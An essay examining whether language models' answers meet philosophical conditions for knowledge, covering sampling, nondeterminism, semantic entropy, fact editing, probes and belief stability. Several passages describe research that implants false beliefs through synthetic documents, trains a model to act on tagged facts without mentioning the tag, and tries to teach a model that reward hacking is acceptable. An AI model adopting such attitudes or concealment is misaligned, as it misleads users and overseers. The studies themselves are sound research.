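The comparison is also weak for long answers, because the model uses each drawn word to compute the next ones. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and an early draw can change its line of argument. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine a woman with a random lottery in her brain that gives her, at each deduction, a one-in-a-million chance of inferring something false without noticing. Over a million deductions, her chance of making at least one error is about 63%. A model that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a word that ruined its answer at each of 10,000 words would face the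 same risk, unless it caught its own mistakes.

Suppose all her deductions happen to go right. If competent deduction preserves knowledge, she knows the conclusion, but the risk she ran suggests she doesn't. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio leave the puzzle open, and note that a danger at the start of a process may no longer be close by the end. Whatever the solution, draws like these are steps towards the answer, so they belong to the method.

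When a user simply trusts the output, the random choice of words is always part of the user's method of forming beliefs, whether or not a wrong word was a slip.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, which protects the user from one source of error, but it also hides how large the lead was. If Berlin's score were ahead by 3 in one model and by 0.01 in another, the second model would answer Berlin only 50.2% of the time at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, both should answer Berlin every time, so a researcher who repeated the prompt would see no difference between them, though a tiny change in the scores could flip the second model's answer. If Hamburg had the lead of 0.01 instead, greedy decoding would make the model wrong every time, while drawing at random would make it right about half the time.

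### Temperature zero in practice

Many systems don't give identical outputs even at temperature zero. This is because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

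Thinking Machines Lab found that the scores after one person's prompt depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its routines add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The usual explanation was that graphics chips do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. The lab found that this wasn't the main cause, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time.

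To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or fragments of words), which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. Queens is part of New York City, so both are true and this first split doesn't breach method-wide safety. The lab counted different texts, not false ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often a busy server turns a right answer into a wrong one.

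When the researchers used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS later cut the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes checking the text that fast routines produce and redoing it where necessary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is then roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output.

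Setting the seed doesn't solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the draw repeatable but doesn't affect the rounding, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that above temperature zero the rounding can alter the probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the new routines guarantee identical results only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can change responses significantly under greedy decoding. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a small rounding difference near the start can grow into a different chain of thought.

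Rounding usually makes no difference to the next word. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, it changes the choice only when two candidates are almost tied, though the whole text may diverge after that. Ordinary rounding might close a gap of 0.01, but not a gap of 3. If a model did switch from Berlin to Hamburg because the server was busy, that would be very strong evidence that its answer was unsafe. The prompt, weights and settings would be the same, so a defender couldn't plausibly claim that the model had used a different method, or that the user would never have typed the other prompt.

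### Semantic entropy

When researchers have the correct answers, they can measure the effect of random draws with a score such as pass^k, the chance of k successes in a row. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread without an answer key. Entropy is a standard measure of how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. Their version treats meanings, and not strings of words, as the outcomes:

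1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. This gives an estimate of P(c | x), the probability of meaning c given the prompt x.
4. Compute SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x).

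If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them. With natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean Berlin give an entropy of 0. Eight for Berlin and two for Hamburg give 0.50, and five of each give 0.69.

The method aims to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name one mutation of a protein, which is correct, and on another run name a different mutation. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. (The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all of them now old.)

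The method can group answers incorrectly. Llama 2, when asked for the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

Like the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, semantic entropy can't detect stable errors, because it measures only how far the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover mistakes that a model has learned and repeats consistently. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly points out that explanations can be confident, low in entropy and still invalid.

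An entropy of 0 doesn't even prove that the answers are stable. In the example with a gap of 3, ten draws at temperature 1 would all be Berlin about 62% of the time, although each draw has a 1 in 21 chance of being Hamburg. Farquhar and colleagues also used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 90%, which would have excluded Hamburg.

High entropy may count against belief as well as safety. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which proposes another measure of this kind, treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. If so, a correct answer among them isn't knowledge, because the model doesn't believe it. That seems right when the answers split evenly between Berlin and Hamburg, but is much less convincing when 20 of 21 answers are Berlin.

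## Whether the answer would change if the fact did

Rewording a question, adding a falsehood to the prompt and resampling the answer don't change the fact the question is about, so none of them can test sensitivity. A model could answer "Berlin" to a thousand wordings of a question about Germany's capital, and would perhaps have given the same answer even if Germany had kept its capital in Bonn.

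### From the fact to the answer

A model that answers from its weights alone has never seen a parliament or an election. Facts reach its answers only through what people write. Consider the question "Who is the president of the United States?", asked in 2022, when the right answer was Joe Biden. The model's answer tracks the fact if four things are true:

1. From fact to record: if Biden had lost the 2020 election, people would have written that somebody else was president.
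2. From record to training text: the model's makers would have collected enough of that writing.
3. From training text to weights: training on it would have produced weights that carry the other name, instead of a guess based on older or commoner text.
4. From weights to answer: when a user asked, the model would have used what its weights carried.

Counterfactuals don't always chain, so each link has to hold in the case where the earlier links have already changed. If the United States had cancelled the 2020 election, newspapers would not have reported a Biden victory. If they had not reported a Biden victory, they would have reported a Trump victory. It doesn't follow that they would have reported a Trump victory if there had been no election. Roush's account uses conditional probabilities, so the chance that a change gets through all four links is the product of each link's chance of passing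 it on, given that the earlier links have. If each of those chances is 95%, the product is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Nozick's condition holds the method fixed, and the fair way to apply this to a model is to keep the training procedure and let the text vary. A critic might say that the method is to use these particular weights, in which case no stored answer could be sensitive, since the same weights give the same answer whoever wins. But we don't describe people's methods like that. When we ask what a newspaper reader would have believed if Biden had lost, we assume that she would still have read the newspaper and its contents would have been different.

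Whether the model's answer would change depends largely on how the fact would have come to be different. If Biden had lost in November 2020, a model trained on the news of 2021 would presumably have named Trump. If Biden had resigned an hour before the user typed the question, the same model would still have named Biden. Sensitivity depends only on the closest case in which Biden isn't president, and it isn't obvious which of these is closer.

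### Three tests

Researchers can't rerun an election, but they can interfere with the later links, or wait for a fact to change.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | With the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered text | The training text and, through it, the weights | The fact and the public record | Replace reports of Biden's inauguration with reports of a second Trump term, then train on them |
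| Fact editing | The weights, directly | The fact, the record and the training text | Alter a model that answers Biden until it answers Trump |
| A fact that changed after training ended | The fact and the record | The training text and the weights | In 2022, ask a model whose text ended in 2020 |

The first test covers the last two links, and the second covers only the last. In the third, an unaided model will miss the change, so the test mainly shows whether the model outputs the old answer or a warning that it may be out of date.

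### Editing a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to its encoding of the landmark's name, then restored the original internal values one place at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Restoring the middle-layer values at the end of the name had the largest effect.

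Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of one such layer as a store that returns a value for each key. If W is the layer's weight matrix and k is the key for the Space Needle, then Wk is what the layer returns about it. ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v is a value chosen to make the model give the new answer. C is estimated from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text and helps limit the damage to other facts. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v.

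Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns much lower probability than to the truth. In 7,500 trials, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one 100.0% of the time in the original wording and 96.4% of the time in other wordings. For neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining on the false statement reduced that figure to 40.4%. But an edit worked in only one direction, so changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle did not change the landmark it gives for Seattle.

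Someone who came to believe that Trump took office in 2021 would also change their mind about who became First Lady. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests for such consequences with a set of 5,000 edits. Its six criteria include whether the model combines the new fact with others it has stored, applies the edit under another name for the same subject, and keeps unrelated facts about the subject. Three editing methods, tried on five models, changed the chosen fact but often failed to change what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. Researchers still use the test, though *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing the test's scores too freely, because they count only the edits that took hold, in one case 18 out of 100.

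These results are weak evidence about sensitivity. A successful edit shows that the answer depends on the weights, which was not in dispute, and a failure to update related answers shows that the edit was crude. If Trump had won in 2020, no engineer would have had to edit the model's answer about the First Lady separately, because journalists would have written about her too.

### Implanting a fact with documents

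Training a model on altered text comes closer to what would have happened if the fact had been different. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how deeply the model believed them. Some concerned events after the model's training text ended, and others earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson's supposed refusal to join a new tour in 2022. The rest were plausible-sounding technical claims or plainly absurd claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

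For each fact they compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a newer editing method called AlphaEdit, and further training on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They measured depth of belief in three ways:

- *Generality:* whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure when it writes code for an oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.
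- *Robustness:* whether the model keeps the fact when told to examine its beliefs, when asked to criticise a text that contains it, and during a four-turn argument with another model.
- *Internal representation:* whether a probe of the model's activations can tell the implanted fact from a true one.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. The prompts made the model use the false facts but not defend them, while the documents made it do both, except with the most absurd facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning hardly weakened the implanted beliefs. In a smaller Llama model, a probe trained specifically to expose implanted falsehoods failed to detect any about events after the training text ended, and failed to detect three of the five about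 earlier events. It detected most of the others.

The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. When Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the sources by rewriting the documents to cite respected institutions, fictional ones or none, the model believed them about equally.

The link from training text to weights therefore seems to hold well when the text is plentiful and consistent. The document counts don't show how much text a model needs to learn a fact initially, because Slocum and colleagues were usually overwriting something a finished model had already learned. I also wouldn't count the weak belief in absurd facts against the model's sensitivity. If gravity had followed a different law, every physics book would have been different, whereas these models were trained on the real physics books first and the false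 documents afterwards. A model that resists a few thousand documents because they conflict with everything else it was trained on may be behaving sensibly.

Later work found both easier ways to implant beliefs and limits to what they do. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted how often it acted on a false fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, this rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also hardly surfaced when they decoded its internal activations. Under push-back, though, the model gave up these facts more readily than a model trained on documents about a single fact. (A further round of training rewarded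 the model for not mentioning the tag, which, they warn, makes the behavioural scores harder to trust.)

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to try to teach Llama 3.3 70B the attitude that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the flaws. The hope was that a model with this attitude could learn to cheat on tasks without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents did not have that effect. The result is weak evidence about ordinary facts, such as the name of a president, because an attitude to cheating is very different from them.

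### Models that stop at different years

Comparing a model trained before a fact changed with one trained afterwards lets a real change pass through all four links. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) made this comparison possible in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* with a series of small models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. They gave every model a list of three successive presidents with the years they took office, and had it fill in the next name.

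For the president who took office in 2021, all 22 models whose text ended in 2020 or earlier were wrong, and the four later ones all answered Joe Biden. Across six elections, the models were right in 67 of the 83 cases where the election fell within their text, and never right about a later one. Twelve of the 16 misses were about Barack Obama. Five misses, including one of those twelve, concerned presidents who had won but not yet taken office when the text ended. The models for 2008 and 2009 did not yet name Obama, those for 2010 to 2014 did, and those from 2015 on went back to George W. Bush. Nothing about the 2008 election had changed, and reports of it were presumably still in the text, so the failure must lie in the last two links. In an earlier version of the test, reported in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), the original BERT showed a similar weakness and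 was right about only two of the four presidents its text covered.

The results for 2021 are what we would expect if the answer depends on the fact, although a year of new text changes much more than the president's name. An earlier answer in the series, from the model for 2018, could have been right by luck. It named Donald Trump as the president who would take office in 2021. If Trump had won, the answer would have been correct, but it could not have depended on an election still two years away.

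*NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and tested on filling in the job titles of American presidents. The model failed on those who took office outside that period, except George W. Bush, whom it identified as a president because he shares a surname with his father. If Al Gore had won in 2000, the model would still have called Bush a president, so its true answer was not sensitive.

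The period a model's training text comes from can also affect its answers about other periods. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past by comparing the probabilities they gave to different answers. Talkie-1930, trained on nineteenth- and twentieth-century text, did best. Some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than chance on certain tasks because they gave modern answers higher probabilities than authentic ones.

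### Following the source and following the fact

A model that follows altered text is sensitive to its sources, but it is sensitive to the fact only if those sources would have been different had the fact been different. Sutradhar and Roger's model is an extreme case, because it accepts almost anything somebody puts in the tag. Its answers would track the news if a careful editor filled in the tag every morning, but they would also repeat whatever lies a liar put there.

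Someone who learns from an encyclopedia that Berlin is the capital of Germany would have believed it was Hamburg if a prankster had swapped the volume for one that said so. This shows that her belief depends on what she reads, but not that she doesn't know the capital. Her actual belief tracks the fact because the editors would have printed Bonn if the capital had been Bonn. If the editors had copied the entry from a source that nobody checked, her belief might not track the fact, however carefully she read. Similarly, experiments with invented documents can show that a model learns what it reads, but finding out whether the usual text tracks the facts requires studying the people who write it.

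The human reader has one advantage over Slocum and colleagues' model, which treated respected and invented institutions alike. She can give less weight to an encyclopedia with an unknown publisher, while a model like theirs depends more heavily on the general quality of its text. Checking that the model's beliefs support one another wouldn't make up for this. The stability score devised by Dies and colleagues measures whether a belief survives alongside the model's other beliefs, and a well-constructed fiction could score well.

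### Permanent truths

Suppose a model says that gravity weakens approximately with the square of distance, however the question is worded. Textbooks have repeated this for centuries, and the law could not easily have been different. If the model also gives the right answer in every nearby case, its answer is safe, even by the method-wide standard.

It is much harder to tell whether the answer is sensitive. Researchers can alter the textbooks but not the law of gravity. If that law were different, there might be no planets with stable orbits, and so nobody to write textbooks or train models. Such a world has no bearing on the answer's safety, but the answer's sensitivity depends entirely on what would happen there.

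Sensitivity is fairly easy to test with the question of who is president, because the office changes hands and researchers can compare models trained before and after a change. But for the same reason, an answer from memory is less safe, since the president could easily have resigned or died after training ended. The facts best suited to testing sensitivity are therefore among those for which relying on a model's memory is riskiest.

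If sensitivity is a condition on knowledge, we have to leave open whether the model, or a schoolchild who learned it from a textbook, knows the law of gravity. This seems to me a good reason to prefer safety here, as in Sosa's case of the rubbish chute. If we can't test whether the answer would change if the law did, that is no evidence that the answer is lucky.

### Inherited correction and live correction

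In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) gives a way to describe what a stored answer can and can't respond to. He assesses an "arrangement", which is the model and any records, tools and reviewers used for the task. An output is *answerable* to its subject if a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

A model without tools can have derivative answerability. Before its training, people compared claims with the facts and corrected them, and the text may preserve the results. Reynolds does not think training on human writing is enough for this, because propagandists also revise their work, but to please an audience or a party, and a model trained on their writing inherits corrections of the wrong kind. Live answerability requires a route by which a new mismatch between claim and fact can still affect the output. The model trained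 in 2021 may have inherited the effects of many journalists' checks on who won the election, but this morning's resignation cannot change its answer.

An arrangement needs what Reynolds calls corrective control to detect and repair new errors. Corrective control has five features. Information about the change must reach the arrangement. The arrangement must be able to register the mismatch, and its check must not simply repeat the original error. The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a correction, and the arrangement must be able to make it in time. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with an independent monitor that raises a correct alarm whenever the readings drift. If everybody ignores the alarm, only the last feature is missing.

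Sensitivity does not require corrective control. An ordinary thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even if nothing monitors it. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" for patterns of support that make success predictable, and distinguishes this from Nozick's conditions on knowledge.

Retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, gives the model access to current records. With a good search, the answer could reflect the resignation within minutes, without retraining. But the search may use an out-of-date index, return only half of the relevant passage, or pick a page that shares the question's wording but doesn't answer it. Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when it runs but doesn't supply the record. He also predicts that retrieval will help much more with questions that records can answer than with those that need a fresh measurement, such as a patient's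 current blood pressure. He has designed experiments to test this but hasn't yet run them on real systems.

The model must also use the page over its memory. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trains a related skill, reasoning from a document. It alters real documents so that a teacher model can't answer from memory, and trains other models on the teacher's written reasoning. On one test of learning from documents, this and a further round of training raised accuracy from 17.5% to 32.9% where the documents were fictional or of unclear origin, but only from 9.0% to 14.1% where they were public. Familiarity with the public documents may have limited the gain, though those documents may also just have been harder.

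Retrieval can make an answer more sensitive to the fact but less safe, because a search that can find a report of this morning's resignation can also find a hoax about a resignation.

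## Stable internal states and unstable outputs

A model can have the right information, in its weights or on a page it has just retrieved, and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" to a short wording of a question about Germany's capital and "Hamburg" to a long one. Suppose also that researchers can tell, from the numbers the model computes before answering, whether it treats "Berlin is the capital of Germany" as true, and they find that it does in both cases.

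If the model's belief is the internal state the researchers read, it was the same and true under both wordings. The belief then has method-wide safety, at least across those two wordings, and the answer "Hamburg" was something like a slip of the tongue. But if the belief is whatever the model is disposed to answer, it changed with the wording and lacks method-wide safety.

The choice between these views matters only if internal readings do stay fixed while answers flip, and the evidence for that is mixed.

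### How a probe works

Researchers take such readings with a probe, which they usually train like this:

1. Collect a few thousand statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the language model and record its activations, the intermediate values, at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each statement.
3. Find weights w and a constant b for which the formula below gives high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones.
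4. Test the formula on statements that played no part in step 3.

P(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Training the probe adjusts only w and b, so the language model doesn't change.

The labels in step 1 record what is true, not what the model believes. The probe may therefore learn to read something in the activations that only correlates with truth in the training set, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained a probe to read whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, and it scored 0.96. When they removed the premises, so that the conclusion had nothing to follow from, a probe still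 scored 0.82.

A probe may also read information that the model never uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. The model didn't always do much worse, even though a probe could easily read that information before it was removed.

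To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter that information and see whether the answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth on models instructed to tell the truth or to deceive. The internal features that lined up best with the probe did not necessarily drive the models' behaviour.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

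The best-known evidence that models contain more than they express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge by ranking. For a question q, take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, and let S be some way of scoring answers. Then

K(q) = the share of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher

They compute K with scores from the model's output probabilities, then again with a probe's scores. If the probe gives a higher K than every output score they try, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

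One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, while the probe did so in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" first overall.

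Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answers above all the wrong ones.

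This is evidence that some information doesn't reach the output, but it doesn't show that the information is stable. The definition of K for a fact averages over all the ways of asking about it, and full knowledge requires a perfect ranking in every wording. This is similar to all-phrasings accuracy, but applied to the inside of the model. The experiment, however, used only one wording of each question, because sampling and marking a thousand answers to each already took a lot of computation. It therefore doesn't show whether the probe would still have ranked "Volvo Buses" first if the question had been "Who makes the Volvo B58?"

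Villuri and colleagues did vary the prompt. They first asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning. The model answered yes every time, so it was right half the time, although the probe could distinguish the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

Most of what the probe found turned out not to be hidden at all. Before a model answers yes or no, it computes a score for each word. Let

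m = score of "yes" − score of "no"

The model answers yes whenever m is above zero, and m was always above zero. But m tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, so it contained most of the information needed to identify them. The cut-off was too low, and raising it to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the values of m to centre on zero.

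Villuri and colleagues then tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and orders of the options, which gave 90 combinations with meaningful answer words. Accuracy depended closely on how far the scores were from the cut-off, while the models' ranking of valid above invalid conclusions varied much less. For Qwen3-4B, correcting the cut-off reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2. This is the clearest case here of a stable internal state in a model whose answers change with the wording. But when the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion, one order of the options almost completely reversed Qwen3-4B's ranking.

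A misplaced cut-off can't account for Gekhman and colleagues' results. K depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. They also included a score much like m, the probability that the model would call an answer true when asked, and the probe still did better. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over m was 0.076 for the smallest model and only 0.008 for the 8B one. Models may therefore lose more information between their internal states and their outputs when they recall obscure facts than when they check short arguments.

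A stable ranking also may not amount to a belief. An AUC describes a whole collection of statements, not any single one. If m is 3.1 for a valid conclusion and 2.7 for an invalid one, the model's scores distinguish them, but the second is classified as invalid only once somebody chooses a cut-off between the two. Villuri and colleagues chose theirs using the correct answers to other problems, or using the fact that half of the conclusions were valid. A defender who says that the small model "really believed" the invalid conclusions were invalid is therefore attributing to it a classification that the researchers helped to make.

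### When the internal reading changes too

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether models give unstable answers because their internal representation of truth is unstable. They took four sets of true and false statements and altered them by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, or changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how well two kinds of probe, and the models' own true-or-false judgements, distinguished true statements from false ones in ten models.

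With the original statements from the simplest set, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity. They fell faster for the model's own judgements than for either probe, so the internal states were somewhat more stable than the outputs, though not constant. Translating the statements lowered scores more than the change in perplexity would suggest, whereas negating them made little difference to one of the probes.

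The decline was at least as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test, so a correct answer is poor evidence of a stable internal state behind it. Larger models did not consistently decline less. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, had the steepest decline on one of the probes, and the small Gemma-3 4B had the flattest.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set of statements. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences might have scored badly on misspelt ones just because the same information was represented differently. Since even the new probes did worse, some of the information had become harder to find anywhere in the layers they tested. But retraining can also conceal a change. If truth were represented by one direction among the activations after one wording and by the opposite direction after another, two separately trained probes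 would both score well. The later layers of the model, whose weights are fixed, might still process true statements as false and false ones as true in the second case.

These results don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who used one wording to measure how much a model encodes beyond what it outputs. A model could rank Berlin above Hamburg more firmly internally than in its output and still lose that ranking when the question has three typos. The results probably differ from those of Villuri and colleagues because the two groups changed different things. Villuri and colleagues mostly changed the instructions and the permitted answers and left the conclusion alone, while Haller and colleagues changed the sentence that the model had to judge. The two wordings about Germany's capital also differ in the sentence itself, though far less than Yoda's word order does. Haller and colleagues left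 out natural paraphrases because they are hard to generate reliably.

Internal readings can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model may represent information as factual at the beginning and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This happened to information the conversation was about, while the representation of general information mostly stayed the same. So when a user has talked a model out of a correct answer, one can't assume that the model still represents that answer as factual.

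### Invented cities and real ones

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how stable models' internal states and outputs are under the same changes, in an experiment called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). Their paper, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 open models, tested on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. Some statements were true, some were false, and two kinds were neither true nor false of the real world. One kind came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The other contained names made up by a program, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

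For the outer test, they first asked each model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They then asked again after putting 100 statements from fiction, or 100 with made-up names, in front of the question. The retraction rate is

ρ = (true statements the model stopped calling true) / (true statements it had called true)

The table gives the median rate across the 21 models for two of the subjects.

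| Statements added to the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names, spelt like real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up names, spelt like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |

A hundred sentences about made-up places like Norminsk made the typical model stop affirming the locations of about half of the real cities. The difference between made-up names and fiction was smaller for medical statements.

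Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Bikini Bottom probably appeared in a model's training text, so the model can place it as fiction, but it has nothing to connect Norminsk with. To rule out spelling as the cause, they used two sets of made-up names, one with letter pairs matched to real names and the other with letter pairs matched to fictional names. Both sets destabilized the models more than fiction did. The models also gave the made-up names the lowest probabilities, as expected for unfamiliar words.

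Part of the effect may occur because a long run of meaningless sentences leads a model to expect another one and choose "neither true nor false". The retraction rate counts that choice the same as "false". A model that moved from "true" to "neither" would fail adherence, but it wouldn't have affirmed anything false about the city, so the high rates don't directly measure failures of method-wide safety. Some retractions may even have been improvements, since one of the supposedly true statements that models gave up was "A violin is a string."

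In the inner test, Dies and colleagues retrained the probe with the fictional or made-up statements labelled as true, then applied it to the same activations as before. The rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medical uses and 8% for definitions. The activations for "The city of Surat is located in India" were identical in both conditions and only the probe's dividing line could move, so the low rates show that relabelling moves the line very little. The test didn't measure whether the models went on believing the truth while their answers changed, because Dies and colleagues never read the activations with the hundred sentences in the prompt. They would have needed that reading to learn whether the model still represented Surat's location as true with the sentences about Norminsk in its prompt.

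### Stability among beliefs

The graded stability score described earlier uses a probe to measure how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. The idea goes back to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should remain probable given anything the person doesn't reject. He allows no exceptions, but Dies and colleagues made the requirement a matter of degree.

The score seems to measure more than confidence. In the typical model, a belief's probability alone explained only 39% to 47% of the differences in stability, depending on the subject. In almost every pair of models, the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or unstable for their probability. Some of this agreement could come from testing all the models on the same statements with the same kind of probe. The experiment with user objections also showed a weak connection between the score and behaviour.

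The exact values, such as the typical average of 0.88 for cities, are less reliable. They depend on the threshold for belief, which could be as low as a third because the probe had three classes. A different estimate of the same conditional probabilities put most scores close to 1, though it ranked the beliefs similarly.

A false belief can score highly on this kind of stability if the model's other false beliefs support it, so stability does not guarantee safety. A belief can also be safe without being very stable. Suppose that 12% of the other statements would shake a model's belief about Oslo, but users are very unlikely to mention any of them. The belief could still be safe. If only 1% would shake it, but that 1% includes a rumour that half of all users mention, the model could easily give a false answer. The score gives every statement the same weight, whereas safety depends on which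 statements could easily have appeared in the prompt.

### Competence and guidance

Gekhman and colleagues compare hidden knowledge to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A speaker who is tired or interrupted may produce an ungrammatical sentence and still know her language. Someone who can't recall an actor's name, but recognises it as soon as she hears it, knew it all along. On this view, the safety condition applies to the model's internal belief, and a changed output counts against that belief only if the internal state changed too.

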